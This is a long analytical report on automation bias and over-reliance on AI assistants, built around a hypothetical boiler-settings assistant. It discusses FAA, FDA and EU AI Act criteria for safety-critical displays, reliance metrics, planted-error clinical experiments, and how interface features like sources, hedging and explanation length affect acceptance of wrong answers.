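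Trained users can check some of what a display shows. A householder might believe the figure of 1,200 millibars, whereas an engineer could check it, so the same screen could be safety-critical for householders and only informational for engineers. A rating should therefore name the intended user. However, training does not supply facts missing from the screen. If the assistant does not show which edition of the manual an answer came from, even an engineer with thirty years' experience cannot tell.

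Some trained users do not want this responsibility either. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers would benefit from having less liability, so this is weak evidence about what doctors can detect. But it suggests that a developer should not list "the doctor will check" as a safeguard without asking the doctors.

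The second step is easiest to defend for the content of a screen. If the information needed to spot an error is absent, the user cannot spot it without going elsewhere. In the boiler assistant, different errors need different information:

| Error | What could make it visible |
|---|---|
| The model swaps two pressure values | The extract from the manual, next to the answer |
| Retrieval returns a replaced manual | The edition date and a notice that a newer edition exists |
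| The engineer picks the wrong boiler | The boiler's name and photograph, next to the setting |
| The calculator assumes the wrong unit | The calculation, with its units |

Showing the extract would not reveal that the manual had been replaced, because the answer and the extract would agree, and showing the edition date would not reveal the swapped values. A designer therefore has to know which errors are likely before deciding what to show. The effect of style, such as a confident tone or a neat layout, is harder to predict and needs experiments. But the argument holds if content alone can make some errors visible, although engineers might still ignore an edition date in small grey type.

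A display can be safety-critical even when the harm starts with the model's error and the screen only passes it on, because criticality measures how much a component can contribute to harm, not who deserves the blame. The screen would be harmless if the model and everything behind it were always right. But a boiler's relief valve also matters only when the pressure gets too high, and it is still safety-critical.

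Redesigning the screen can stop as many dangerous answers from getting through as improving the model. Suppose the assistant gives 20 dangerous answers in a thousand and engineers catch half of them, so 10 get through. If the developer halves the model's errors and engineers still catch half, 5 get through. If the developer instead redesigns the screen so that engineers catch three quarters of the original 20, 5 also get through. Improving the model may well be cheaper or more reliable, and is sometimes the right choice, but a team that sees the model as the only cause won't compare the two options.

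The FAA's classes imply fairly directly that the rating can change while the model stays the same. For example, an assistant whose only serious error is to swap two values would be critical informational if the screen shows only its answer. The same assistant would be informational if the screen also shows the two labelled values from the manual beside the answer, and tests show that engineers readily notice the mismatch.

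The military rating would be harder to change. An extract on the same screen is not fully independent of the answer, since a retrieval fault could affect both. Adding the extract might improve the catch rate considerably without justifying a move from category 2 to category 3. A separate gauge reading would be a better reason for the move. This seems right, because the military categories are meant to reflect independent protection, and a better screen provides only some of that.

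A screen that can show a plausible error is safety-critical only if the error could cause serious harm before anyone notices it. An engineer might easily overlook a wrong total on an invoice, but it would not injure anyone. An order for a part that obviously does not fit would be noticed before it did harm. The FAA also has a "non-safety" class for components whose faults could not lead to harm.

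The worry is more reasonable for applications that deal only with dangerous subjects. Language models often produce wrong answers that read just like right ones, so nearly every answer screen in such an application could be critical informational. The class would then be accurate but not much help in setting priorities, so a team would have to rank the screens by the severity of the harm and the share of errors that users catch.

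### The FDA's test for medical advice software

American law uses a similar idea to decide which medical software the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as scans and heart traces.
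2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, gives the agency's current interpretation. The FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs and explaining in plain language how they developed and validated the software. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

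Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate one with the same functions that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because that prediction is more urgent.

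Two of the FDA's other examples come close to a controlled comparison of interfaces, because the programs differ mainly in what they show the professional. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient by analysing a database of clinical study results, using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. It gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows warnings from the drugs' labels. The FDA does not class it as a device. The other program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but provides none of those things, and the FDA classes it as a device. In both cases the agency assumes that the professional has enough time and training to assess the studies.

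These examples are a regulator's judgements about hypothetical products, so they do not show that doctors catch more errors when they have the full reports. The FDA also lets developers put much of the explanation in the labelling, which includes accompanying documents that a busy doctor may never open. It does say some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach works.

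Whether software is regulated as a medical device does not determine whether it is safety-critical. Software that warns of dangerous drug interactions can fall outside device regulation if it properly explains the basis for its warnings, but a missed interaction could still kill a patient. A hospital analysing its own system should therefore treat that software as safety-critical.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

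The 2022 edition of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* was stricter about advice that offered only one answer. The main differences that affect reliance are these:

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
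| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third criterion as a specific output | Can receive the same leniency, for example for long-term heart risk |
| Time-critical advice | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Causes of automation bias | Single answers and urgency | Urgency |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user |

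Under the 2026 guidance, developers should also avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. This is a sensible addition, because a doctor can miss an important warning in ten pages of notes as easily as one left off the screen.

Moving the rule on urgent advice caused some confusion. The National Law Review reported that the 6 January version removed most of the language on urgency from the third criterion but left it in at least one place. The FDA deleted the leftover wording in the corrected version. In the industry webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that the FDA still considers urgency under the fourth criterion.

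Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington welcomes the clarifications but finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation. Cooley, another law firm, also describes the changes as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), although it regards the new treatment of single recommendations as a significant departure.

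The medical blog DocNotes is more worried. Its *Clinical decision support* (2026) argues that the guidance gives sophisticated decision software meaningfully more room to operate without FDA oversight. It agrees that doctors should understand why software recommends something, but expects the quality of explanations to vary and considers automation bias a real problem.

Other critics think the FDA makes too much of automation bias. Cooley complains that the agency still supports its concern with a single conference paper from 2004, which predates the widespread use of smartphones. This is a fair criticism of the FDA's citations, but it does not show that the effect is absent from modern software. Sidley (2022), another law firm, argued in response to the earlier guidance that all decision support involves automation, so Congress cannot have thought that automation bias should disqualify software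 from the exemption. That is a good argument against excluding software merely because people might over-rely on it. It has less force against the fourth criterion, which Congress wrote into the law and which many automated products can meet.

The leniency towards single recommendations is harder to justify. The National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. In one of the agency's examples, a program may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the program wrongly dismisses an alternative, the doctor sees nothing to suggest that another diagnosis was possible. The doctor can still review the basis for the diagnosis shown, but must think of the missing alternative unaided. A short list of rejected diagnoses, with reasons, would make this error easier to notice.

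The FDA may soon develop a separate approach for generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this structure, which resembles the engineers' combination of control and severity. But if "independently" covers only what software does without a person, a persuasive screen whose advice doctors nearly always follow would get too low a rating.

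### The EU's definition of a safety component

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. A part that only provides information can qualify. The Act's introductory text gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of safety components in critical infrastructure.

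An interface that works as designed but still misleads people is a difficult case. Suppose the specification for the boiler assistant's screen does not mention edition dates, and an engineer sets the pressure too high after following an answer from an outdated manual. If the screen displayed the answer as specified, it did not fail in the engineering sense. One could argue that it failed at its purpose, which was to help engineers set boilers safely, but this broader reading is uncertain because the Act does not define "failure" or "malfunctioning".

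The screen might still qualify because it fulfils a safety function. This would be plausible if it warned engineers about unsafe pressures or made them confirm a setting, but it is less plausible for a page that only displays answers. Oddly, the definition could therefore cover a screen with a badly placed warning but miss one with no warning.

The US rule for space launches avoids this problem. It covers software or data that can present a hazard to the public, in the FAA's words, "by intended operation, unintended operation, or non-operation". A misleading screen that works as intended clearly falls within that wording if it endangers the public. For an internal analysis, a company would do better to use the American wording than the European definition.

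Meeting the EU definition does not by itself make an application "high-risk", the category with the heaviest obligations. An AI system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs an outside assessment. It can also qualify if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of gas, water and electricity supplies. The boiler assistant runs on an engineer's phone and is probably not a component of the boiler, so it might not qualify either way, even if its screen is dangerous.

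Article 14 deals with misleading interfaces more directly for high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Act singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. A display could fail to meet these requirements even when it isn't malfunctioning.

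Under the 2024 text, Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply and for any change to the definition of a safety component.

A warning not to rely too heavily on the answers might make users aware of automation bias without helping them catch more errors. The broader duty to make oversight effective seems to require more than a warning, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and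 border control. Requiring two checkers does not guarantee accuracy. In the British visa case, two members of staff had to agree, and they still upheld more than half of the accusations the software generated.

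## How over-trust arises and how it is measured

A legal duty to make human oversight effective achieves little if the overseer has stopped looking for errors. Much of the research on why overseers stop looking comes from ships, cockpits and factories, but it also applies to a heating engineer using a phone.

### Why people stop checking

People tend to check a system less once they have seen it work. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

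A good record can mislead even an attentive user. Suppose the boiler assistant gives a wrong pressure setting in 2% of its answers. After 50 answers, about 36% of engineers will have received no wrong setting (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If engineers notice only half of the errors, about 61% will have noticed none (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). They take the errors they miss for correct answers, so the engineers who check least may well have the highest opinion of the assistant.

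People may also carry trust over from one task to another. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean how well a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. An engineer's trust has low specificity if they believe the assistant's pressure settings because it writes good invoices. "Resolution" is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. It is poor if the engineer trusts the assistant nearly as much on a 30-year-old boiler as on a current one, even though the assistant is much worse on the older one. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that were beyond the AI.

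A heavy workload can reduce checking because checking takes attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An engineer who checks every answer in a quiet training room may check far fewer with a customer waiting and a second fault to find. A test of the boiler assistant should therefore include those distractions.

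Whether people rely on a system also depends on how much effort it takes to check it. Lee and See point out that time and effort affect whether people use automation they trust. By the same reasoning, an engineer who doubts the assistant may still follow it if checking the manual means going to the depot, and a survey of trust would miss this.

People may also spend less time on a task when a machine has already done part of it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean time two radiologists took to read an exam from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose by 28%. The study does not show that the shorter reading time caused the missed cancers, and the sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening would.

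Even a careful reviewer may check only what the AI has listed. Siddique argues that safety engineers who start from an AI-generated list of hazards will mostly verify the items on it, because that task has a clear end and visible progress, while the search for missing hazards is open-ended. He estimates that verification takes 60% to 70% of their effort, but this figure is an assumption in his model, not a measurement. An engineer who does find a missing hazard may also doubt it because the AI did not mention it. Teams that use a language model to list safety-critical components could therefore make their own list first.

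Some users lack the knowledge to check an AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about research on medical advice, reports that physicians use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople are more likely to adopt the explanation as their thinking. But physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Knowledge may therefore protect people less when the answer appears first, as it does in most chat applications.

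### Calibration debt

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence supports. People rely on a system more as it repeatedly gives them satisfactory results, but the level the evidence supports stays lower and varies with the task. Severe failures may be too rare to correct the habit, so the first sign of the mismatch may be a serious accident.

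Suppose engineers check 90% of the assistant's settings against the manual in their first week and 10% after six months, while the assistant consistently gives 20 wrong settings per thousand answers. If checking catches every error it covers and nothing else catches any, 2 wrong settings per thousand answers get through in the first week and 18 after six months. A company that monitored only the assistant's accuracy would miss this increase.

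The idea is plausible, but Kasneci and Kasneci illustrate it with a schematic graph rather than measuring it. It is also hard to say how much reliance the evidence supports, because that depends on how serious an error would be. An accuracy of 98% may justify sending an invoice unread but not setting a gas pressure unchecked. Some of the early checking may also have been unnecessary, in which case less checking would be an improvement. A company could still get a rough warning by recording how often engineers open the manual and comparing this with the measured error rate for the same type of question.

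### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures need only a set of answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice given

If people stop every wrong answer that they reject, the catch rate is 100% minus the over-reliance rate.

In an invented test, engineers write down their own settings for 100 questions, see the assistant's answers and then give their final settings.

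| Engineer's first answer | Assistant's answer | Questions | Final answer follows the assistant | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The assistant gave 20 wrong answers and engineers accepted 10 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 50%. They rejected 9 of its 80 right answers, so the under-reliance rate is about 11%. Neither rate can be calculated from the overall acceptance rate of 81% alone.

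On half of these questions, the engineer had already reached the assistant's answer, so accepting it was not really reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes several measures that deal with this problem by comparing people's answers before and after advice. One is the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the advice. If the engineer and the assistant made different mistakes in the table's last row, they disagreed on 50 questions and the engineer switched on 31, or 62%.

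Two further measures, which Schemmer and colleagues devised, separate good switches from bad ones:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

In the table, these are 21 ÷ 30 = 70% and 8 ÷ 12 = 67%. Ideally both would be 100%.

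For a safety analysis, the over-reliance rate is a better measure than relative self-reliance, which excludes the last row, where the engineer was wrong from the start. Excluding that row suits studies of persuasion, because the advice did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. But six engineers in that row still accepted a wrong setting, which would endanger a householder just as much as if they had been right at first.

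Asking engineers to commit to an answer before they see the advice may also change how much they rely on it. If people defer more when they see the advice first, the test could underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. A team could run the test both with and without asking for a first answer.

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moved toward the advice with the "weight of advice", which is (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer). An engineer who first chooses 12 millibars, sees advice of 17 and settles on 14 has a weight of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the engineer adopted it completely.

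These measures work less well for long conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept one sentence of an answer and reject the next, or gradually adopt a chatbot's framing of a problem without making any single decision that can be measured. They suggest also tracking how much users edit the output and whether they open its sources. The problem is serious for research on topics such as career advice, but less so for the boiler assistant, because the most dangerous part of its answer is a number.

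Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that evaluations based on trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system should also want to know when it is useful, because a useless system isn't worth buying even if clinicians rarely over-rely on it.

Users' confidence is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested a diagnostic aid for clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 62.5% when the aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Participants felt more confident with the aid, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and their confidence did not match the aid's accuracy.

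### Experiments with planted errors

A system that is usually right produces few errors to study, so researchers often add errors deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

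| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences are very large, but they may reflect both correct suggestions helping the radiologists and wrong ones misleading them. To measure the harm separately, an experiment also needs ratings made without any suggestion.

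*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI, which wrongly marked an aneurysm on some of them. On those scans, inexperienced readers found nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to help, but nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study clearly were not.

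Later trials used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

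Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the gap came entirely from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in those cases. This is good evidence that training does not remove over-trust. But the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than working alone.

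*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used a similar design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians could consult recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases, and those who also saw accuracy ratings scored significantly higher. This adds to the evidence that what an interface displays affects how well people handle wrong advice.

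Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using errors its assistant actually made. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the assistant's answers with their sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

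Relative AI reliance was 110 out of 171, or 64%, and relative self-reliance was 31 out of 48, or 65%. The physicians did not follow the assistant blindly, but they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them. When they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

Other trials found less over-reliance. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. If all 12 were among the 120, about one wrong prediction in ten led to such harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no systematic difference between the notes physicians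 wrote with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

### What incident reports add

Experiments cannot show how often over-reliance causes harm in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for cases of over-reliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. They had three language models classify 1,339 incidents by title and description, and counted the 147 (11%) that all three classified as over-reliance. The yearly number of these incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, while their share of all reported incidents was sustained.

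The researchers' instructions to the models covered more than accepting wrong advice. They included people who followed AI without checking it and organisations that let AI decide alone "when human judgment was needed". They excluded deliberate misuse, deepfake scams and errors with no human element.

To test the classification, one of the researchers read 100 of the incidents without knowing the models' votes. The researcher and the models agreed on 78, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's κ = 0.53). The models had labelled 50 of the sampled incidents as over-reliance according to the appendix, but 37 according to the results table. The 11% is therefore only a rough estimate.

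The figure is also a share of reported incidents, not of all uses of AI. If an engineer accepts a wrong setting from an AI system and nobody connects it with the later breakdown, no report will mention over-reliance. The database is useful for finding examples, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that a user will miss an error.

### The user, the design and the organisation

The CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) attributes over-reliance to users, technical design and organisations, with a case study for each.

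Their example of user factors is Tesla's Autopilot, which assists drivers but needs their constant attention. Shortly before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot in 2016, the company's president wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while reading emails. In that accident, the driver was watching a film and ignored several alerts, and the car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The US road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, so the case involves design as well as user factors.

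On technical design, Kahn and colleagues compare two aircraft makers. Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, whereas Boeing lets pilots override the automation. Both approaches have good safety records but have also had accidents. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and a flurry of alerts made it very hard for them to recognise what was happening. Some critics thought that Airbus's protections had also eroded pilots' skills. The case shows that a confusing interface can cause even trained people to fail, but it is weaker evidence of over-trust because the crew already had control.

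Two American missile defence systems illustrate how organisations can influence over-trust. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS have similar functions, including modes in which they can fire without human input. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that training emphasised "rote drills". In 2003 Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. A company that gives engineers ten minutes per boiler and praises them for speed could also encourage over-trust, even if the screen displays a clear request to check.

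Encouraging people to distrust a system can also lead to deaths. The Navy trained AEGIS crews to be more sceptical of the system and to take more decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one.

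### When people should accept the advice

Rejecting good advice is common too. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley call this "disuse" and say that false alarms commonly cause it. Suppose one boiler in a thousand has a dangerous leak, and an alarm detects every leak but also goes off for 2% of safe boilers. Across a thousand boilers, it will sound about 21 times, but only one of those alarms will be real, so an engineer who starts to ignore it is responding naturally to experience.

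People may gain little from a system that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. The physicians may have rejected good advice or asked the model worse questions than the researchers did. Language models reportedly now outperform physicians in diagnosis, treatment recommendations and several other tasks (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026).

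If users cannot tell a system's good answers from its bad ones, and the system is usually better than they are, accepting its answers gives them the best chance of being right. In the invented test above, engineers got 62 answers right alone and 79 with the assistant, assuming that the two who rejected wrong advice in the last row stayed wrong. An engineer who accepted every answer would have got 80 right, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. A high over-reliance rate therefore does not prove that users are behaving foolishly.

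However, accuracy gives every error the same weight. If the eight wrong settings that engineers rejected could have killed someone, and the nine mistakes they kept were trivial, their judgement was worth far more than the one answer they lost by using it. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error, times the chance that a check will catch it, times the cost of the harm, exceeds the cost of the check. With a 2% error rate and a check that catches 90% of errors, it is worth spending up to 36p per check when an error would be a £20 invoicing mistake, and up to £180 when it would cause £10,000 of damage.

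Better models make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users may catch a smaller share of them, because the remaining errors look more convincing. A team should therefore measure the catch rate again when it upgrades the model, particularly for the few answers that could cause serious harm.

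## Interface features that make AI output look authoritative

An authority cue is an interface feature that makes output seem reliable whether or not it is correct. If the boiler assistant gives a pressure of 17 millibars instead of 12, an engineer might doubt a bare "17" but accept "17.0 millibars (maker's manual, page 42)", although both are wrong. Designers can't simply remove these features, because most of them are also useful. The page reference, for example, makes the wrong figure more convincing, but checking it is also the quickest way to find the mistake.

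Researchers study these cues by asking people how much they trust an answer or by recording how often they accept wrong answers. Only the second method measures how often people catch errors, and trust can rise even as acceptance of wrong answers falls. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. When the researchers added links to sources, participants accepted 68% of the assistant's wrong answers instead of 78%, but their average confidence in their own answers to those questions rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Confidence ratings alone would have suggested that the links made over-reliance worse.

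*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, also measured acceptance. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, half of which were wrong. The researchers rewrote some of these answers to express doubt.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted |
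|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 78% |
| | Answer and explanation | 83% |
| | Answer and sources | 68% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 77% |
| *I’m Not Sure, But…* | Answers without hedging | 67% |
| | Impersonal hedges on half the answers ("It's unclear, but...") | 60% |
| | First-person hedges on half the answers ("I'm not sure, but...") | 52% |
| | No AI | 35% (gave the same wrong answer unaided) |

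The last row gives a baseline, in which people without help got about a third of these questions wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong answers roughly doubled that share. Kim and colleagues had no group that answered without help, and they deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so some of the 78% reflects mistakes that participants would have made anyway.

### Position and the single answer

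People may rely more on an answer at the top of a screen because they read it first and then stop, or because they assume that a search engine puts its best result at the top. Neither experiment in the table tested this by moving the same answer up or down a page. The closest evidence is that physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Prominence is useful for warnings, so "This boiler comes with two types of burner" should appear above the pressure setting.

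A single fluent answer can hide disagreement between sources that would have prompted a check. An engineer who searches the web and finds 12 millibars on two pages and 17 on a third can see that something is wrong. If an AI assistant reads the same pages and writes one paragraph recommending 17, the engineer never learns of the conflict.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants without AI reported using their own internet searches for an estimated 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. This shows that AI answers can displace searching. The study did not compare a single answer with several, so it does not show that a single answer is worse. The AI's answers also included links, which many participants said they had used.

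People may think an answer looks complete but still be unable to judge it. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 15 people used chatbots for health information. The replies often looked comprehensive at first glance, but participants struggled to decide what was relevant and trustworthy. Technical language did not always impress them, and four older adults lost confidence in their own evaluation when the chatbot replaced their words with medical terms they did not know.

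A single answer is still better in some situations. An engineer who smells gas needs one clear instruction, not three sources to compare.

### Length and explanations

Longer answers can seem better researched even when the extra text adds nothing useful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where 179 of the 301 participants read answers from three language models and estimated the probability that each was right. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

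Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

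This is good evidence about confidence, although the models are now old. It is weaker evidence about how often people accept errors, because the experiment did not report how length affected their final answers.

Explanations mostly made participants in Kim and colleagues' study more likely to accept answers, even though a wrong answer ought to have a bad explanation, which could in principle expose the error. Acceptance rose from 67% to 78% for right answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, but accepting more wrong ones would still be too great a risk if the answers were gas pressures.

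Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. For example, the assistant wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The 70% acceptance rate is still worrying, because a reader could have spotted the contradictions without any special knowledge.

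An explanation is therefore useful only if it contains something the user can check. If the assistant writes that 17 millibars "ensures efficient combustion", the engineer can't tell whether the figure is right, because the same words would fit 12 millibars. If it writes that 17 millibars is the setting for the 24-kilowatt model, an engineer working on an 18-kilowatt boiler could notice the mistake.

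### Precise numbers and stated confidence

When a colleague reports a pressure of 17.3 millibars, we can reasonably assume that someone measured it. A language model can produce 17.3 as easily as 17, so the precision of its figures is not evidence that anyone measured them.

A precise figure can also hide earlier doubt. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported output into a polished product that no longer shows its uncertainty. The boiler assistant might draft "probably 17, but the manual covers two burners", and the software might then extract the number and put "17.0" in a service report. The next engineer to read the report would see no sign of a problem.

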